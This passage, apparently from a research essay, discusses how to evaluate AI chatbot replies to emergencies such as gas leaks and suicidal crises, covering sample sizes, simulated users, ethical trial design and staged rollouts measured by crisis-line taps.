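About 700 people are enough to measure each factor's average effect, but probably too few to answer the most useful question, which is whether one factor's effect depends on another. For example, a lead-in might do no harm in a 100-word reply and a lot in a 300-word one. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points between those two effects takes about four times as many people, roughly 2,800. That is 353 people for each reply, and each additional reply would need another 353. Smaller effects also take more people to detect, with a rise from 60% to 65% requiring about 1,470 per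 group.

The researchers should run a small pilot first. If 95% of people go outside whatever the reply contains, a better reply can hardly raise that number, and the researchers should change the scenario to give the user more reason to stay inside. They should also repeat the experiment with other emergencies, such as a possible stroke, because a single alarm scenario can't represent them all.

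### Calm volunteers and simulated users

The volunteers would be sitting comfortably with no gas in the house. Researchers could add a countdown or the speech-and-arithmetic task used in stress experiments, but those tasks have mostly small effects and don't make anyone fear for their life. The study would probably underestimate how many frightened people stop reading early. It might also overestimate how many people need persuading, because the volunteers would only be imagining the headache that would help convince someone in real danger.

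Testing crisis-line referrals on volunteers who aren't suicidal may be even more misleading. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), people ranked six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Their favourite was to acknowledge the person and then show crisis resources, which ranked above showing the resources immediately. But the preference for resources or a handover over continued conversation was weaker among people at higher risk. It scored +1.30 among those with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with some, and +0.07 among those with at least two markers of risk. A developer who tested only on the first group would overestimate how much the people at highest risk want a quick referral.

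Researchers rely on simulated users because they are cheap and put nobody in danger. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used chat histories donated by 22 people to simulate months of conversation with a crisis in the middle. The simulations revealed problems that a test of one reply would miss, such as advice given before the person was ready and a frequent lack of follow-up. Reviewers judged 87.9% of the simulated messages to be true to the person described, compared with 88.0% of real messages.

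Simulated users may not make the same decisions as real people, even if they write like them. Patients simulated by GPT-4o chose the right level of care far more often than the real participants in Andrew Bean and colleagues' trial. In VERA-MH, clinicians found the simulated users mostly realistic as people with mental health problems but only somewhat realistic in how they communicated. The users' openness about their thoughts matched their instructions in only 36.5% of ratings.

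A more basic flaw of simulated users is that a language model processes the whole reply, however long it is. It therefore can't show whether a person would have skimmed or stopped reading before word 211. Researchers can instruct the model to stop early, but then the result reflects their guess about when people stop.

### Testing with people in danger

The only way to be sure how people in danger respond is to study them, and that is difficult to do ethically. Researchers can't randomly give someone in crisis a reply they believe is worse. They also can't easily ask for consent, because the person would have to read a long form before getting the reply.

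An acceptable trial would compare two replies that both meet current standards and that experts can't choose between. The Koko trial similarly gave everyone the list of crisis services and varied only what came next. For crisis replies, both groups could see the same crisis line number in a banner that stays on the screen, while the model's text varies in length or in whether one sentence of acknowledgement comes before the number. People could agree to tests of an app's safety messages when they sign up. An independent board should be able to stop the trial if one group does worse.

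These precautions also make the result harder to apply. A banner that everyone sees will reduce any difference between the two texts' effects, so a trial that finds no difference might only mean that the banner works. An ethical trial is hard to imagine for a physical emergency such as a gas leak, since experts already agree that "go outside" should come first, so the evidence there will have to come from volunteers.

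### Counting calls and taps

AI companies already change their models for hundreds of millions of people, usually without a trial. They could learn more from such a change by testing it in stages. A company would give the new version to a small random share of users, compare them with everyone else, and extend it only if the results were good. It could start with users who have shown no sign of crisis, to check that the new version doesn't add crisis line numbers to unrelated replies, such as those about homework.

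Only a large company could run this test, because it needs so many people. Suppose 2% of users in a suicidal crisis tap the link to a crisis line, and the company wants to detect a rise to 2.5%. The formula gives about 13,800 people per group. Belli and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that about 1.2 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT, so the two groups together would be about 2.3% of one week's total. A small charity with its own app might never reach enough people.

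Taps are a poor measure of safety, though. People tap by accident or out of curiosity, and some hang up before anyone answers. Others read the number on a laptop and dial it on a phone, which the app can't record. The count also misses people who wake a flatmate or go to a friend's house. Saltz and Leibowicz describe people who avoid crisis lines because they fear a psychiatric hold. If a reply led one of them to call a sister, it would have worked, but the company would record it as a failure.

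A rise in taps can hide harm, because a cold reply might send some users straight to the crisis line and make others close the app and tell nobody. The company should also count how many people stop writing right after the reply, and ask users a day later what they did. Most Koko users never answered that question, and those who didn't may have been the worst off. Crisis lines could provide some of the missing information by asking callers how they got the number and whether the chat had made it easier to call.
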